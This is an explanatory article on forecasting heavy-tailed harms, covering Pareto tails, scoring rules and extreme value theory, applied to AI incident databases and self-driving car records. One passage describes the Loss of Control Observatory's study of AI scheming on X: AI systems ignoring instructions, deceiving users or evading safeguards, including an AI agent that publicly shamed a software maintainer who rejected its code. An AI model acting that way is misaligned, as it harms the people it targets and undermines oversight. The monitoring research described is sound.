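# Forecasting and scoring quantities driven by rare extreme events, with AI incidents as the case

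## Why averages fail when one event dominates

One or two events can account for most of the deaths from natural disasters or wars, or most of the cost of nuclear accidents. Statisticians call such quantities heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are frequent enough for a few of them to make up much of the total. Many everyday statistical tools, including the average of past years, the trend line and the usual ways of scoring forecasts, work less well on these quantities. Insurers and hydrologists have long dealt with this problem. It now matters to people who forecast harm from AI, because the AI incidents on record (events in which an AI system did harm or came close to it) may be a poor guide to the largest harm such a system could do.

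Height makes a good contrast because it is thin-tailed, which means that probabilities fall so fast beyond the usual range that no single person has much effect on the sum. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, by the physicist Newman, says that most adults are around 180 centimetres tall and that the tallest and shortest men in the Guinness book measured 272 and 57 centimetres, a ratio of 4.8. Adding the tallest man to a group of a thousand men who average 180 centimetres raises the average by less than a millimetre.

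A few disasters can account for a large share of all disaster deaths. The United Nations' *The human cost of disasters* reports that the international database EM-DAT recorded 7,348 natural disasters between 2000 and 2019, excluding epidemics, with about 1.23 million deaths. According to UNDRR, the UN office for disaster risk, the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004 killed 226,400 people, the Haiti earthquake of 2010 about 222,000 and Cyclone Nargis in 2008 over 138,000. Those three caused about 48% of the deaths. The other 7,345 disasters killed an average of about 88 people each. Including the three nearly doubles the average to 167, which doesn't describe a typical disaster or an extreme one.

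### The Pareto distribution

The simplest model of a heavy tail bears the name of Vilfredo Pareto, who noticed that a fifth of the population owned four fifths of the land in Italy. It fits on one line:

P(X > x) = (m/x)^α, for x ≥ m

X is the size of a loss and m is the smallest loss the model covers. The left-hand side is the exceedance probability, the chance that a loss is larger than x. The tail exponent α determines how fast that chance falls as x grows, so a smaller α means larger extreme losses. Losses above 1,000 are a hundred times rarer than losses above 100 if α = 2, but only ten times rarer if α = 1. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that estimates the largest outcomes from the largest observations, uses the shape parameter ξ instead, which is 1/α for heavy tails. Newman quotes the exponent of the probability density, which is α + 1, so his 2.1 is 1.1 here.

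The exponent α also determines which averages are finite. Losses can be sorted into bands of 1 to 10, 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000 and so on. When α = 1, losses in each band are ten times rarer and ten times larger than those in the band below, so every band adds the same amount to the mean. The bands never end, so the mean is infinite. When α is above 1, the contributions shrink from band to band and add up to a finite mean, αm/(α − 1). When α is below 1, they grow, and the mean is again infinite. The variance depends on squared losses, which grow faster, so it is finite only if α is above 2. Chen and Wang (2024) show in *Infinite-mean models in risk management* that the nth moment, the average of the loss raised to the power n, is infinite exactly when α ≤ n.

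Exponents below 1 are common in records of loss. Statisticians estimate them from the largest losses observed. Chen and Wang collect published estimates of 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquake losses, about 0.7 for some wind catastrophes, about 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, and 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) estimates 0.5 to 0.6 for the cost of nuclear accidents. It also gives a rule of thumb that the largest accident in a catalogue accounts for roughly 1 − α of the total cost, or 40 to 50% here.

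War deaths have a finite mean, since no war can kill more people than are alive, but Cirillo and Taleb note in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) that the data look at first like a case of infinite mean. Chen and Wang defend using infinite-mean models for such quantities because they often fit the data better than the alternatives, and because capping them or giving them a lighter tail can produce unstable or misleading answers. In practice, according to Newman, an infinite mean implies that the average of any actual sample is finite but can differ so much from the average of the next sample that it does not reliably predict it.

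The Pareto is the easiest heavy-tailed distribution to calculate with, but not every heavy tail is a Pareto tail. *Optimal Catastrophe Bond Design and its Applications to Climate Change Risk* (2026) finds that US severe-storm losses from 1980 to 2024 are strongly skewed, with a pronounced upper tail. It calls for a heavy-tailed model, but that does not settle which one. *Quantile and Log-Quantile Least Squares for Robust-Efficient Fitting and Validation* (2026) reports that, for 32 damaging US hurricanes of the twentieth century, the logarithms of the damages spread about evenly on either side of the centre. This pattern fits the lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) and its relatives, but not a Pareto. Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes on probability, warns against taking comfort from this. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), he says the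 lognormal "cheats" because it behaves like a thin-tailed quantity when its variance is small and like a very heavy-tailed one when its variance is large.

### A worked example

Let the smallest loss be 1 (in millions of dollars, say) and let α = 1.1. This value of α is plausible, since Newman's estimate for the largest American fortunes, converted to this notation, is 1.09.

Suppose losses follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 and a tail exponent α of 1.1. The mean loss is 1.1/0.1 = 11, while the median, the level that half of all losses exceed, is 2^(1/1.1), or about 1.9. The chance that a loss exceeds the mean is (1/11)^1.1, or about 0.07, so roughly 93% of losses are below the mean. In *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions*, Taleb and Douady (2014) derive that the largest fraction q of losses accounts for a share q^((α − 1)/α) of the total.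 For the top 1% of losses, that share is 0.01^(0.1/1.1), or about 66%.

| Group of losses | Smallest loss in the group | Share of the long-run total |
|---|---|---|
| Largest half | 1.9 | 94% |
| Largest 10% | 8.1 | 81% |
| Largest 1% | 66 | 66% |
| Largest 0.1% | 534 | 53% |
| Largest 0.01% | 4,329 | 43% |

More than half of the total comes from losses so rare that a list of a thousand contains, on average, one of them.

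Distributions also differ in how large a loss is likely to be once it has passed some level. In a bell curve, Taleb notes, values beyond four standard deviations average only slightly more than four. In a Pareto distribution, losses beyond x average x·α/(α − 1), which here is 11 times x. Losses above 66 average 724. The exceedance probability at 66 is 1%, but the expected harm above that level (the average harm contributed by outcomes beyond it) is 0.01 × 724, or 7.2 out of the overall mean of 11. Two hazards with the same exceedance probability can therefore differ greatly in expected harm above that level.

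### Why a short record runs low and then jumps

Suppose an analyst averages a record of 100 losses from this distribution. Losses above 534 account for 53% of the true mean of 11, but each loss has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being that large, so about 90% of such records contain none. Those records average about 5.1, less than half the true mean. The remaining 10% or so contain at least one loss above 534 and average about 67. Weighting the two groups by how often they occur gives 11, so the sample average is correct across all possible records taken together, even though it is too low in most of them.

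If a record of 100 losses averages 5.1 and the next loss is 1,000, the average jumps to about 15, even though the hazard has not changed. Anyone who plots the running average year by year will see a steep deterioration, followed by years of apparent improvement as ordinary losses bring the average back down.

More data improves the sample average of a heavy-tailed quantity only slowly. Sokolov and Eliazar (2009) show in *Sampling from naturally truncated power laws* that for α between 1 and 2, the sample average has no systematic shift and its errors shrink as n^(1/α − 1), where n is the number of observations. At α = 1.1, halving the error takes 2,048 times as much data, compared with four times as much for a thin-tailed quantity. For α below 1, in a finite population, the typical sample average is far below the population's. With α = 0.5 and a sample of one member in a hundred, their formulas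 give a median sample average of about 1% of the true one, and a chance of about 6% that the sample average exceeds the true one. Taleb calculates that to match the precision 30 observations give for the average of a bell curve, a one-sided heavy-tailed variable needs 737 observations at α = 1.5 and nearly 1.9 million at α = 1.25.

Taleb and Douady drew simulated samples from the α = 1.1 distribution and computed the share of the total that came from the top 1% in each. The true share is 66%, but the average was 41% in samples of 1,000 and still only 61% in samples of 100 million. An analyst who uses such a sample to check whether a few events dominate will therefore tend to underestimate how much they do.

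Cirillo and Taleb examined 565 armed conflicts from the past two thousand years, each with more than 3,000 casualties, and put the true mean at no less than one and a half times the average in the data. Natural disasters killed an average of about 60,000 people a year over 2000–2019, but UNDRR notes that no year after 2010 passed 35,000. Someone who started counting in 2011 would have had nine years of consistent figures, all far below the twenty-year average.

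The largest loss on record does not limit future losses either. Taleb gives the example of an engineer who builds levees to the height of the worst past flood, even though that flood itself exceeded every flood before it. Newman shows that the expected largest of n Pareto losses grows in proportion to n^(1/α). In the worked example, a record ten times as long has an expected worst loss about eight times as large.

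### How many, how large, how much in total

A forecast of harm can be about the number of events, the size of each one, or the total. Actuaries call the first two frequency and severity. If the sizes do not depend on the number, the expected total is the expected number times the mean size. At the worked example's mean of 11, ten losses a year give an expected total of 110. When α is 1 or less, the mean size is infinite, so the expected total is infinite too, however few events there are.

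The number of disasters can grow much faster than the number of deaths they cause. EM-DAT lists 4,212 natural disasters for 1980–1999 and 7,348 for 2000–2019, an increase of 74%, part of which may reflect better reporting. Deaths rose by only 3%, from 1.19 to 1.23 million, while economic losses rose by 82%. Within the later period the count was fairly steady at around 367 a year, so predicting 367 every year would have worked fairly well. That forecast would have given almost no information about deaths, which passed 200,000 in each of 2004, 2008 and 2010. A good record of forecasting the number of incidents is therefore weak evidence of skill at forecasting their harm, and a rising count is weak evidence that harm is rising.

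A question about size can also be asked in yes-or-no form, such as whether any loss this year will exceed 66. With ten losses a year, the probability is 1 − 0.99^10, just under 10%. Such questions are convenient because the outcome is clear and a probability is a complete answer, but they leave out how far above 66 the loss might go.

### Scoring a forecast

Comparing forecasters requires a rule that turns a forecast and an outcome into a score. When each forecast is a single number, the choice of rule determines what that number should represent. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) explains that squared error favors reporting the mean, while absolute error favors reporting the median. The two are nearly equal for height, but in the worked example they are 11 and 1.9, and a request for "your best estimate of the next loss" does not specify which one to report.

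Probability forecasts avoid that ambiguity, provided that the scoring rule is proper. Write S(P, y) for the penalty that a forecaster pays for issuing forecast P when y happens, and S(P, Q) for the average penalty if outcomes really follow the distribution Q. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, call a rule proper if

S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q,

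and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P = Q. In words, a forecaster who believes Q expects to do best by reporting Q. Lower is better under this convention; some authors reverse the sign.

The Brier score applies to yes-or-no events and equals (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. If a forecaster believes the chance of an event is 30%, reporting 0.3 gives an expected penalty of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21, while reporting 0.1 raises it to 0.25. The absolute difference between p and y is not a proper score. Under that rule, the same forecaster expects a penalty of 0.42 for honestly reporting 0.3 and only 0.30 for reporting 0, so the rule rewards forecasters for denying that the event can happen.

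The logarithmic score is −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability, or for a continuous quantity the probability density, that the forecast gave to what happened. With natural logarithms, a forecaster who said 30% gets a penalty of 1.20 if the event occurs and 0.36 if it does not. If the event occurs, the penalty is 4.61 for a forecaster who said 1% and infinite for one who said 0, whereas the Brier score never exceeds 1. Both scores are widely used. Waghmare and Ziegel note that the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

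For a numerical quantity such as next year's losses, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the whole forecast distribution with the number that occurred:

CRPS(P, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

F(x) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most x, and the second term is 1 when x is at or above the actual outcome and 0 when it is below. At each level x, the squared difference between the two terms is a Brier score for the question "will the outcome be at most x?", and the integral adds these scores over all levels. Suppose a forecast gives an 80% chance of no loss and a 20% chance of a loss of 10. Between 0 and 10, F is 0.8. If the loss of 10 occurs, the score is 0.8² × 10 = 6.4. If no loss occurs, the score is 0.2² × 10 = 0.4. The CRPS has the same units as the loss, and it equals the absolute error when a forecast puts all its probability on one number. *Evaluating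 probabilistic forecasts with scoringRules* (2017) states that the CRPS is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean. This condition matters for heavy tails because it excludes every Pareto distribution with α ≤ 1.

Waghmare and Ziegel caution that two proper scores can disagree about which of two flawed forecasters is better, even with unlimited data. Propriety guarantees only that the true distribution scores best in the long run. Every forecaster of a heavy-tailed quantity is flawed to some degree, so the choice of score matters, and the behaviour of these scores on extreme outcomes needs separate treatment.

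Calibration is a property of a series of forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if, among the occasions on which the stated probability was p, the event happened in a fraction p of them:

P(Y = 1 | stated probability = p) = p

If a weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on 50 days and it rains on 15 of them, the forecasts at that level are calibrated, since 15/50 = 0.3. Where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is also calibrated, but tells people nothing about which days are more likely to be wet. Proper scores depend on both calibration and sharpness, which is how concentrated the forecasts are. The forecaster who always says 30% has an average Brier score of 0.21. One who says 10% on half the days and 50% on the other half, and is calibrated at both levels, has a lower, and therefore better, average of 0.17.

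## Counting incidents and projecting the trend

The most direct way to forecast harm from AI is to count recorded incidents, fit a curve to the yearly counts and extend it. Counts are easier to work with than losses because each incident adds one, however severe. If incidents happen independently at an average of 215 a year, each year's count will usually be within 30 of that average, and three years of records are enough to estimate the rate to within about 8%. Estimating the average loss that precisely takes far longer when losses are heavy-tailed.

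Counts also suit many practical decisions. An agency dividing its investigators among fraud, self-driving cars and chatbots needs to know which kinds of incident are increasing, but it does not need to estimate the worst case. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, a paper from the OECD (an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries), sorts incidents into 14 themes and separates those with a growing share of coverage from those that come and go or are declining. Growth in minor incidents may also be an early warning. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) suggest that serious incidents may have milder precursors, so responding to fast-growing types could reduce the risk of catastrophe, though they do not test this. A forecast of total harm also needs the expected number of incidents.

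### Where the counts come from

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of harms and near-harms. Specialists and members of the public submit reports, mostly news stories, and editors group them into numbered incidents. It held 1,200 incidents in October 2025. By September 2026 the numbering had reached 1,697, according to the database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*.

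The pace of additions depends partly on what the editors are working on. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes the 148 incidents that the database added from May to July 2026 and warns against treating clusters among them as measures of how often harm occurs. Reports of manipulated media around an election in Kosovo prompted Atherton to search local coverage there and work backward, so Kosovo accounts for 14 of the 25 new incidents in the category for political influence operations. More than 40 of the 148 incidents happened before 2026.

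The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes an automated system that draws on Event Registry, a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. One language model discards AI-related events that look irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm. The models then classify the individual articles, and each event gets the most common label among its articles. The monitor keeps either 10 or 30 of about 1,000 AI-related events a day; the OECD gives both figures. In mid-September 2026 the OECD listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards, roughly ten times the number in the AI Incident Database. The OECD also notes that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news.

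MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to rate the severity of cases already in the AI Incident Database, and adds none of its own. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* describes a scale that covers 13 kinds of harm, such as physical harm and financial loss, each with five levels from negligible to catastrophic. The model's ratings match expert consensus about as closely as two experts' ratings match each other. The scale leaves out harms that build up across many events, such as job losses, and "negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that kind. MIT finds that malicious use is the largest category, mostly fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, but cautions that voluntary reporting makes some sampling bias inevitable.

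The Loss of Control Observatory looks for a narrower class of event, in which an AI system ignores instructions, deceives its user or gets around safeguards. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, runs it with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes how the researchers searched the social network X for posts that mentioned AI together with misbehaviour or alarm and included an image or a link to a chat. A cheap language model discarded about 95% of the 3.4 million posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. A stronger model then scored the remaining 183,420, out of 9, for evidence of scheming (the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend) or related behaviour. A score of 5 requires a transcript or screenshot for which innocent explanations are less plausible. The scores rank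 cases for follow-up and do not measure harm. After merging duplicates, the researchers had 698 incidents, of which 516 scored 5, one scored 8 and none scored 9. In the incident that scored 8, an AI agent published a blog post shaming a maintainer of a widely used software library who had rejected its contribution.

Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while the posts that passed the first screen rose only 1.7-fold. More talk about misbehaving AI therefore does not explain most of the rise. Greater use of AI agents might explain it, but the study has no figures for how many were running.

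More recent figures show how much a growth rate can depend on the starting month. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), reports that the observatory recorded 158 cases in June 2026 and 306 in July, an increase of 94%, and had identified 1,664 in all by 9 August. Most caused no major harm. But the observatory had counted 319 in the month to 12 March, so the July increase followed a drop and returned the count to roughly its early spring level. Eastern Eye (2026) adds that the observatory considers its numbers an underestimate, because they include only incidents that someone noticed and posted about on X. Most of the people who posted were software developers. The sources also use different units. The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) covers all the July incidents in a single entry.

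### Turning counts into a forecast

The usual starting point is the Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen independently at a steady rate. If the expected number in a period is λ, the chance of exactly k incidents is

P(N = k) = λ^k · e^(−λ) / k!

The variance equals the mean, so a year with 215 expected incidents has a standard deviation of √215, or about 15. To project a trend, the analyst lets the expected number change with time t,

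log λ_t = a + b·t

and chooses a and b to fit the past counts. Each year then multiplies the expected count by e^b.

Incidents often come in bursts, for example when a new tool spreads or when reporters look for similar cases after a scandal. The counts then vary more than a Poisson model allows. A negative binomial model lets the rate vary at random around its mean μ, which gives a variance of μ + φμ², where φ measures the extra variation. With φ = 0.1 and a mean of 215 incidents, the standard deviation is about 70, compared with about 15 under a Poisson model. This widens the forecast for the number of incidents but adds no information about their size.

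The next step is to allow for exposure, the amount of use over which incidents could have happened. If E_t is the number of miles driven or queries answered in period t, the model becomes

log λ_t = log E_t + a + b·t

and b now measures the trend in incidents per mile or per query. Without this term, a fleet that doubles in size looks the same as a fleet that becomes twice as dangerous.

Recent counts also need a correction for late reports. The analyst estimates from past cases what fraction of incidents are reported within a given time, then divides the latest counts by that fraction. For self-driving cars, Abraham and colleagues found an average delay of 170 days. Delays are skewed in the same way as losses, and the lognormal curve they fitted has a median of only about 17 days. On that curve, about 59% of incidents are reported within 30 days and 82% within 180. If two incidents were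 known after 30 days, the estimated total would be about 3.4. The correction is largest and least certain for the most recent months, which matter most to a forecast.

### A forecast of a 6–11-fold rise

The winning entry at a 2025 AI forecasting hackathon applied a Poisson model to the AI Incident Database. The team fitted annual totals, allowing the trend to change in 2021 and giving recent years more weight, and simulated the uncertainty with a negative binomial process. The median forecast rises from 302 incidents in 2025 to 1,902 in 2030 (90% interval roughly 1,250 to 2,500). The team described this as a 6–11-fold increase, but they measured it from 215, the total for 2024. The increase from the model's median for 2025 is about 4–8-fold.

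The team tested the method by forecasting 2022, 2023 and 2024, each from earlier data only. It predicted 91, 120 and 204 incidents, and the database recorded 98, 149 and 215. The average miss was 15.7, compared with 26.4 for a simple rule that scaled up the average of the previous three years. That advantage comes entirely from 2024, when the simple rule missed by 55; the simple rule was closer in the other two years. The 90% intervals covered all three outcomes, but the team had tuned their width on the same three years, so the coverage is weak evidence of how they will perform in future.

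The forecast implies growth of about 44% a year, the same as the increase from 2023 to 2024. Even the bottom of the 90% interval implies about 33% a year for five years. The team designed the model so that the total could not fall, which makes the forecast's steady rise partly an assumption. The model included no exposure term and did not account for reporting delays, although the team recommended work on both.

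Early evidence is compatible with the forecast, which has a median of 438 incidents for 2026. The database's incident numbering rose by about 500 between October 2025 and September 2026, but this is only a rough check because many of the added incidents are from earlier years.

### Self-driving cars as a test case

In an April 2026 study, Abraham and colleagues borrowed their approach from public health, where officials often have to act on incomplete case counts. They took 75 self-driving incidents from the AI Incident Database, covered by 565 reports between July 2014 and February 2025. There were no incidents in 57% of months and never more than four in one month. A Poisson model fitted the monthly counts almost as well as a negative binomial.

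California's records of autonomous miles make it possible to adjust the incident count for miles driven from December 2020 to November 2024. In that period the database recorded 39 incidents and companies drove 23.4 million miles, or 1.67 incidents per million miles. The monthly count was flat and the rate per mile fell slightly, but the decline could be due to chance (p = 0.27). The rate is also imperfect because the miles cover only California, while some of the incidents happened elsewhere.

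Nobody records how much people use tools for making deepfakes (AI-made imitations of real people). As a substitute, Abraham and colleagues used the number of users who had marked eight deepfake programs as favourites on the code-sharing site GitHub, and they also adjusted for web searches. The adjusted series of 296 incidents jumped in March 2022, about a year before the raw counts surged. Because popularity on GitHub is a weak measure of use, they interpret the result as a pattern in reporting rather than a measured change in risk.

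Abraham and colleagues propose that experts assign each type of incident to one of six phases rather than estimate an exact level of risk. To see whether a formula could assign the phases, they first applied fixed rules, based on the level and recent trend of the counts, to every month of the self-driving record.

| Phase | Meaning | Months under the fixed rules |
|---|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | No known incidents | 57% |
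| Rare occurrence | Sporadic incidents, very low rate | 0% |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Incidents growing faster than use | 13% |
| Endemic, unmitigated | Persistently high rate | 10% |
| Endemic, mitigated | Continuing incidents, lower rate and severity | 20% |
| Rare, mitigated | Infrequent and mild incidents | 0% |

They then compared these phases with phases from a more complete source, the collision reports that California requires from companies testing autonomous vehicles. The two series were in the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. In October 2023 the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, but incidents in the AI Incident Database rose because media coverage surged.

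Reading the incident reports worked better than applying the rules. From the reports and general knowledge of the industry, Abraham and colleagues identified Waymo's arrival on California's roads, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and Cruise's exit in 2023. The two Cruise events matched the period of highest risk in the collision records. This supports their case for expert judgement, but they had already analysed those records. A panel that had not seen the records would provide a stronger test.

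### Counting well and missing the harm

The main objection is that, as with natural disasters, a good forecast of the count may be of little use for estimating total harm. The hackathon model's forecast of 1,902 incidents in 2030 would be equally accurate whether all of them were fake advertisements or one was a disaster.

Phases partly address the objection because they separate growth in danger from growth in use. Their definitions also mention severity, so an expert panel could take it into account, but the fixed rules use only the level and trend of the counts.

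Weighting incidents by severity addresses the problem more directly. Abraham and colleagues gave each self-driving incident a weight of 1 if negligible, 3 if minor, 10 if substantial and 50 if severe. The weighted series rose slightly over time (p = 0.08) while the plain count showed no trend, and the months with many incidents were not always the months with the most serious ones. But 96% of the incidents were rated negligible or minor, and none were rated severe. The scale measured national-security impact, and even the fatal Tesla crash of 2016 and the fatal Uber crash of 2018 were rated below severe on it.

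With those ratings, the weights of the 75 incidents sum to 180. Moving just the two fatal crashes to "severe" would raise the sum to about 275, with more than a third of it coming from those two. Because the maximum weight is 50, no incident, however large, can count for more than 50 negligible ones. A higher maximum would allow for worse events, but if harm is heavy-tailed, the weighted total would then depend mostly on the weight chosen for the top level.

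## Estimating extremes from the largest past losses

An alternative to choosing a weight for the worst incidents is to use past losses to estimate how often losses of any size occur, including losses larger than any on record. In extreme value theory, analysts do this by fitting a model to only the largest losses. Small losses are so numerous that they dominate any model fitted to the whole record, and a model that describes them well can be badly wrong about large ones.

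Cirillo and Taleb (2020) argue in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* that the heavier the tail, the more of the useful information lies in the extremes, and the closer ordinary events come to noise. They call this "the tail wags the dog". In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) add that a quantity's tail exponent can be stable even when its average is too unstable to estimate. They point to the Netherlands, which builds its dykes for extreme sea levels, including levels higher than any on record, rather than for the average. They also reject forecasting tournaments as a way of estimating tails.

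### Two limit theorems

The central limit theorem explains why sums of many independent quantities tend to follow a bell curve. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem is the counterpart for maxima. Let M_n be the largest of n independent losses from the same distribution. Suppose that, after rescaling by suitable constants, the distribution of M_n settles down as n grows, and does not shrink to a single point. The limit must then have the form that *When lookout sees crackle* (2026) gives as

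H(z) = exp{−[1 + ξ(z − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}

This is the generalized extreme value distribution. The parameter μ sets its location, σ its scale and ξ its shape. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy and α = 1/ξ. If ξ is zero, the tail falls exponentially, and if ξ is negative, there is a largest possible value. To use the theorem, an analyst takes the largest loss in each year and fits H to those values. This wastes data, since a year with three disasters contributes only the largest.

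The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem makes use of every loss above a high threshold u. Under the same conditions, if u is high enough, the amount by which losses exceed it approximately follows the generalized Pareto distribution:

P(X − u > y | X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ), for y ≥ 0

Here ξ is the same as in the distribution of maxima, but σ depends on u. When ξ is positive and y is large, the right-hand side is nearly proportional to y^(−1/ξ), which is a Pareto tail. The analyst does not need to know how ordinary losses are distributed. *Intensity-Based Estimation of Extreme Value Models for Highly Censored Data* (2026) notes that no other family of distributions can be the limit for such excesses. This is the main argument for the method, because anyone who extends a tail beyond the data has to choose some curve, and the limit result gives a mathematical reason to choose this one.

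### Estimating the shape and choosing the threshold

The simplest estimate of a positive ξ is the Hill estimator. It averages the logarithms of the k largest losses, each divided by the next largest loss, which serves as the threshold:

ξ̂ = (1/k) · Σ log(X_i / u)

Suppose the five largest losses are 400, 150, 80, 60 and 50. With 50 as the threshold, the ratios are 8, 3, 1.6 and 1.2. The average of their natural logarithms, 0.96, is the estimate of ξ, so α is about 1.04. The standard error of this estimate is roughly ξ/√k, where k is the number of losses above the threshold. Maximum likelihood instead finds the values of σ and ξ that make the observed excesses most probable. Its standard error for ξ is larger, at (1 + ξ)/√k, but it also works when ξ is zero or moderately negative.

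The theorem does not specify how high the threshold must be. *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* (Belzile and Davison, 2026) reviews more than 40 ways of setting it. Ordinary losses distort the fit if the threshold is too low, and the estimates become very uncertain if it is so high that few losses remain. Belzile and Davison suggest keeping at least 20 or so losses.

Many of the checks use a property called threshold stability. If the generalized Pareto distribution holds above u, it also holds above any higher level v, with the same ξ and a scale of σ + ξ(v − u). For ξ below 1, the average excess over v is then

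(σ + ξ(v − u)) / (1 − ξ)

which rises in a straight line as v rises. Analysts usually look at several plots together, because each has a weakness.

| Plot | What to look for | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of losses above each size, on logarithmic axes | A straight line with slope −α | Other distributions also look straight over a limited range |
| Average excess over each threshold | A rising straight line | The points furthest out average very few losses |
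| Estimate of ξ at each threshold | A level stretch | Neighbouring estimates share most of their data |
| Hill estimate for each k | A level stretch | The line is often too jagged to read |
| Largest loss divided by the running total | A fall towards zero, if the mean is finite | The fall can be very slow |

Belzile and Davison tried the methods on 3,311 summer rainfall totals from Padua, recorded between 1878 and 2016. By eye, the plot of average excesses seems to settle down near 50 millimetres. An automated version of the same plot gave a threshold of 13.58 millimetres, the lowest available, which 663 days exceeded. A rule based on the Hill plot gave 47.6 millimetres, which 54 days exceeded. Under maximum likelihood, estimates of the 100-year rainfall barely changed with the threshold, but estimates based on the Hill method rose steadily as more moderate days entered the sample.

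How to choose the threshold remains an open problem, and many published error ranges omit the uncertainty in that choice by treating the threshold as known. *Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes* (Murphy, Tawn and Varty, 2023) presents a method that selects the threshold automatically and includes the uncertainty about it in the estimates of extremes.

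### A 100-year loss

Suppose an insurer sees an average of ten losses a year above $1 million and estimates a scale of $2 million and ξ = 0.8 for the excesses. It wants the 100-year return level, the loss that it should expect to see exceeded once in 100 years. In that time it expects 1,000 losses above $1 million, so the return level is the size that one in a thousand of them exceeds. With λ losses a year above the threshold and a period of T years,

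x_T = u + (σ/ξ) · [(λT)^ξ − 1]

The return level, in millions of dollars, is 1 + 2.5 × (1,000^0.8 − 1), or about 626. The chance of at least one larger loss is about 10% in any decade and 63% in a century. Losses above the return level exceed it by an average of $2.5 billion.

The result depends heavily on ξ:

| ξ | α | 100-year return level | Mean of losses above $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.67 | $208 million | $6 million |
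| 0.8 | 1.25 | $626 million | $11 million |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | $2.0 billion | Infinite |

With 30 large losses, the Hill standard error is 0.8/√30, or about 0.15, so we can hardly tell these cases apart from the data. The 95% interval for ξ is about 0.51 to 1.09. If the scale stays at $2 million, that interval gives return levels from about $130 million to $3.3 billion. The maximum likelihood standard error is 0.33, more than twice the Hill standard error.

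The standard error of 0.15 understates the likely error unless the 30 losses lie far out in the tail. The Hill estimator treats the tail as an exact Pareto above the threshold, which is true only if σ = ξu, but in this example σ is 2 and ξu is 0.8. Applied to every loss above $1 million, the estimator would give about 1.3 on average instead of 0.8. Applied to losses above $10 million, it would give about 0.86, but only about 1.5 losses a year are that large, so collecting 30 would take 20 years. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would require 256 such losses, or more than 170 years of records.

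The method still does far better than averaging. Taleb calculates that a reliable sample average requires nearly 1.9 million losses at the example's α of 1.25, while the Hill estimate of ξ is within about 18% of the true value after 30 large losses. An insurer who knows only that the 100-year loss is between $130 million and $3.3 billion can at least see that a reserve of $50 million is too small.

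### Pandemics, wars, terrorism and data breaches

Researchers have applied these methods to several kinds of man-made and natural harm, and the estimated tails are very heavy.

| Harm | Record | Losses used for the tail | ξ | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic deaths | 72 events since 429 BC | 25 above 200,000 | 1.62 | 0.62 |
| War deaths | 565 conflicts since AD 1 | 331 above 25,000 | 1.50 | 0.67 |
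| Terrorism deaths | 13,274 deadly attacks, 1968–2007 | Attacks with at least 10 deaths | 0.71 | 1.4 |
| Records stolen by hackers in the US | Breaches since 2014 | 167 above 25,000 records | 2.9 | 0.35 |

For pandemics, Cirillo and Taleb report a standard error of 0.52, so a 95% interval for ξ runs from about 0.6 to 2.6 and includes values below 1, for which the mean is finite. They concede that more data could point to a finite mean, but consider an infinite variance beyond dispute. To test the effect of errors in historical death tolls, they changed every toll at random by up to 20% and repeated this 10,000 times. The estimate of ξ was above 1 every time, but the spread of the estimates was only 0.10, a fifth of the standard error. Most of the uncertainty comes from having just 25 large pandemics, and altering the death tolls does not test that. Recorded Covid-19 deaths later passed seven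 million, but the paper dates from April 2020 and lists 133,500, which is below the threshold, so Covid-19 had no effect on the fitted tail.

The evidence on wars is stronger because 331 conflicts lie above the threshold. The standard error of ξ is 0.12, and when Cirillo and Taleb resampled the conflicts 100,000 times, fewer than 0.5% of the samples gave a ξ of 1 or less. Wars that killed at least five million people began an average of 93 years apart, and the gaps typically differed from that average by more than a century, so they conclude that some sixty years without such a war is far too short to show that wars have become less likely.

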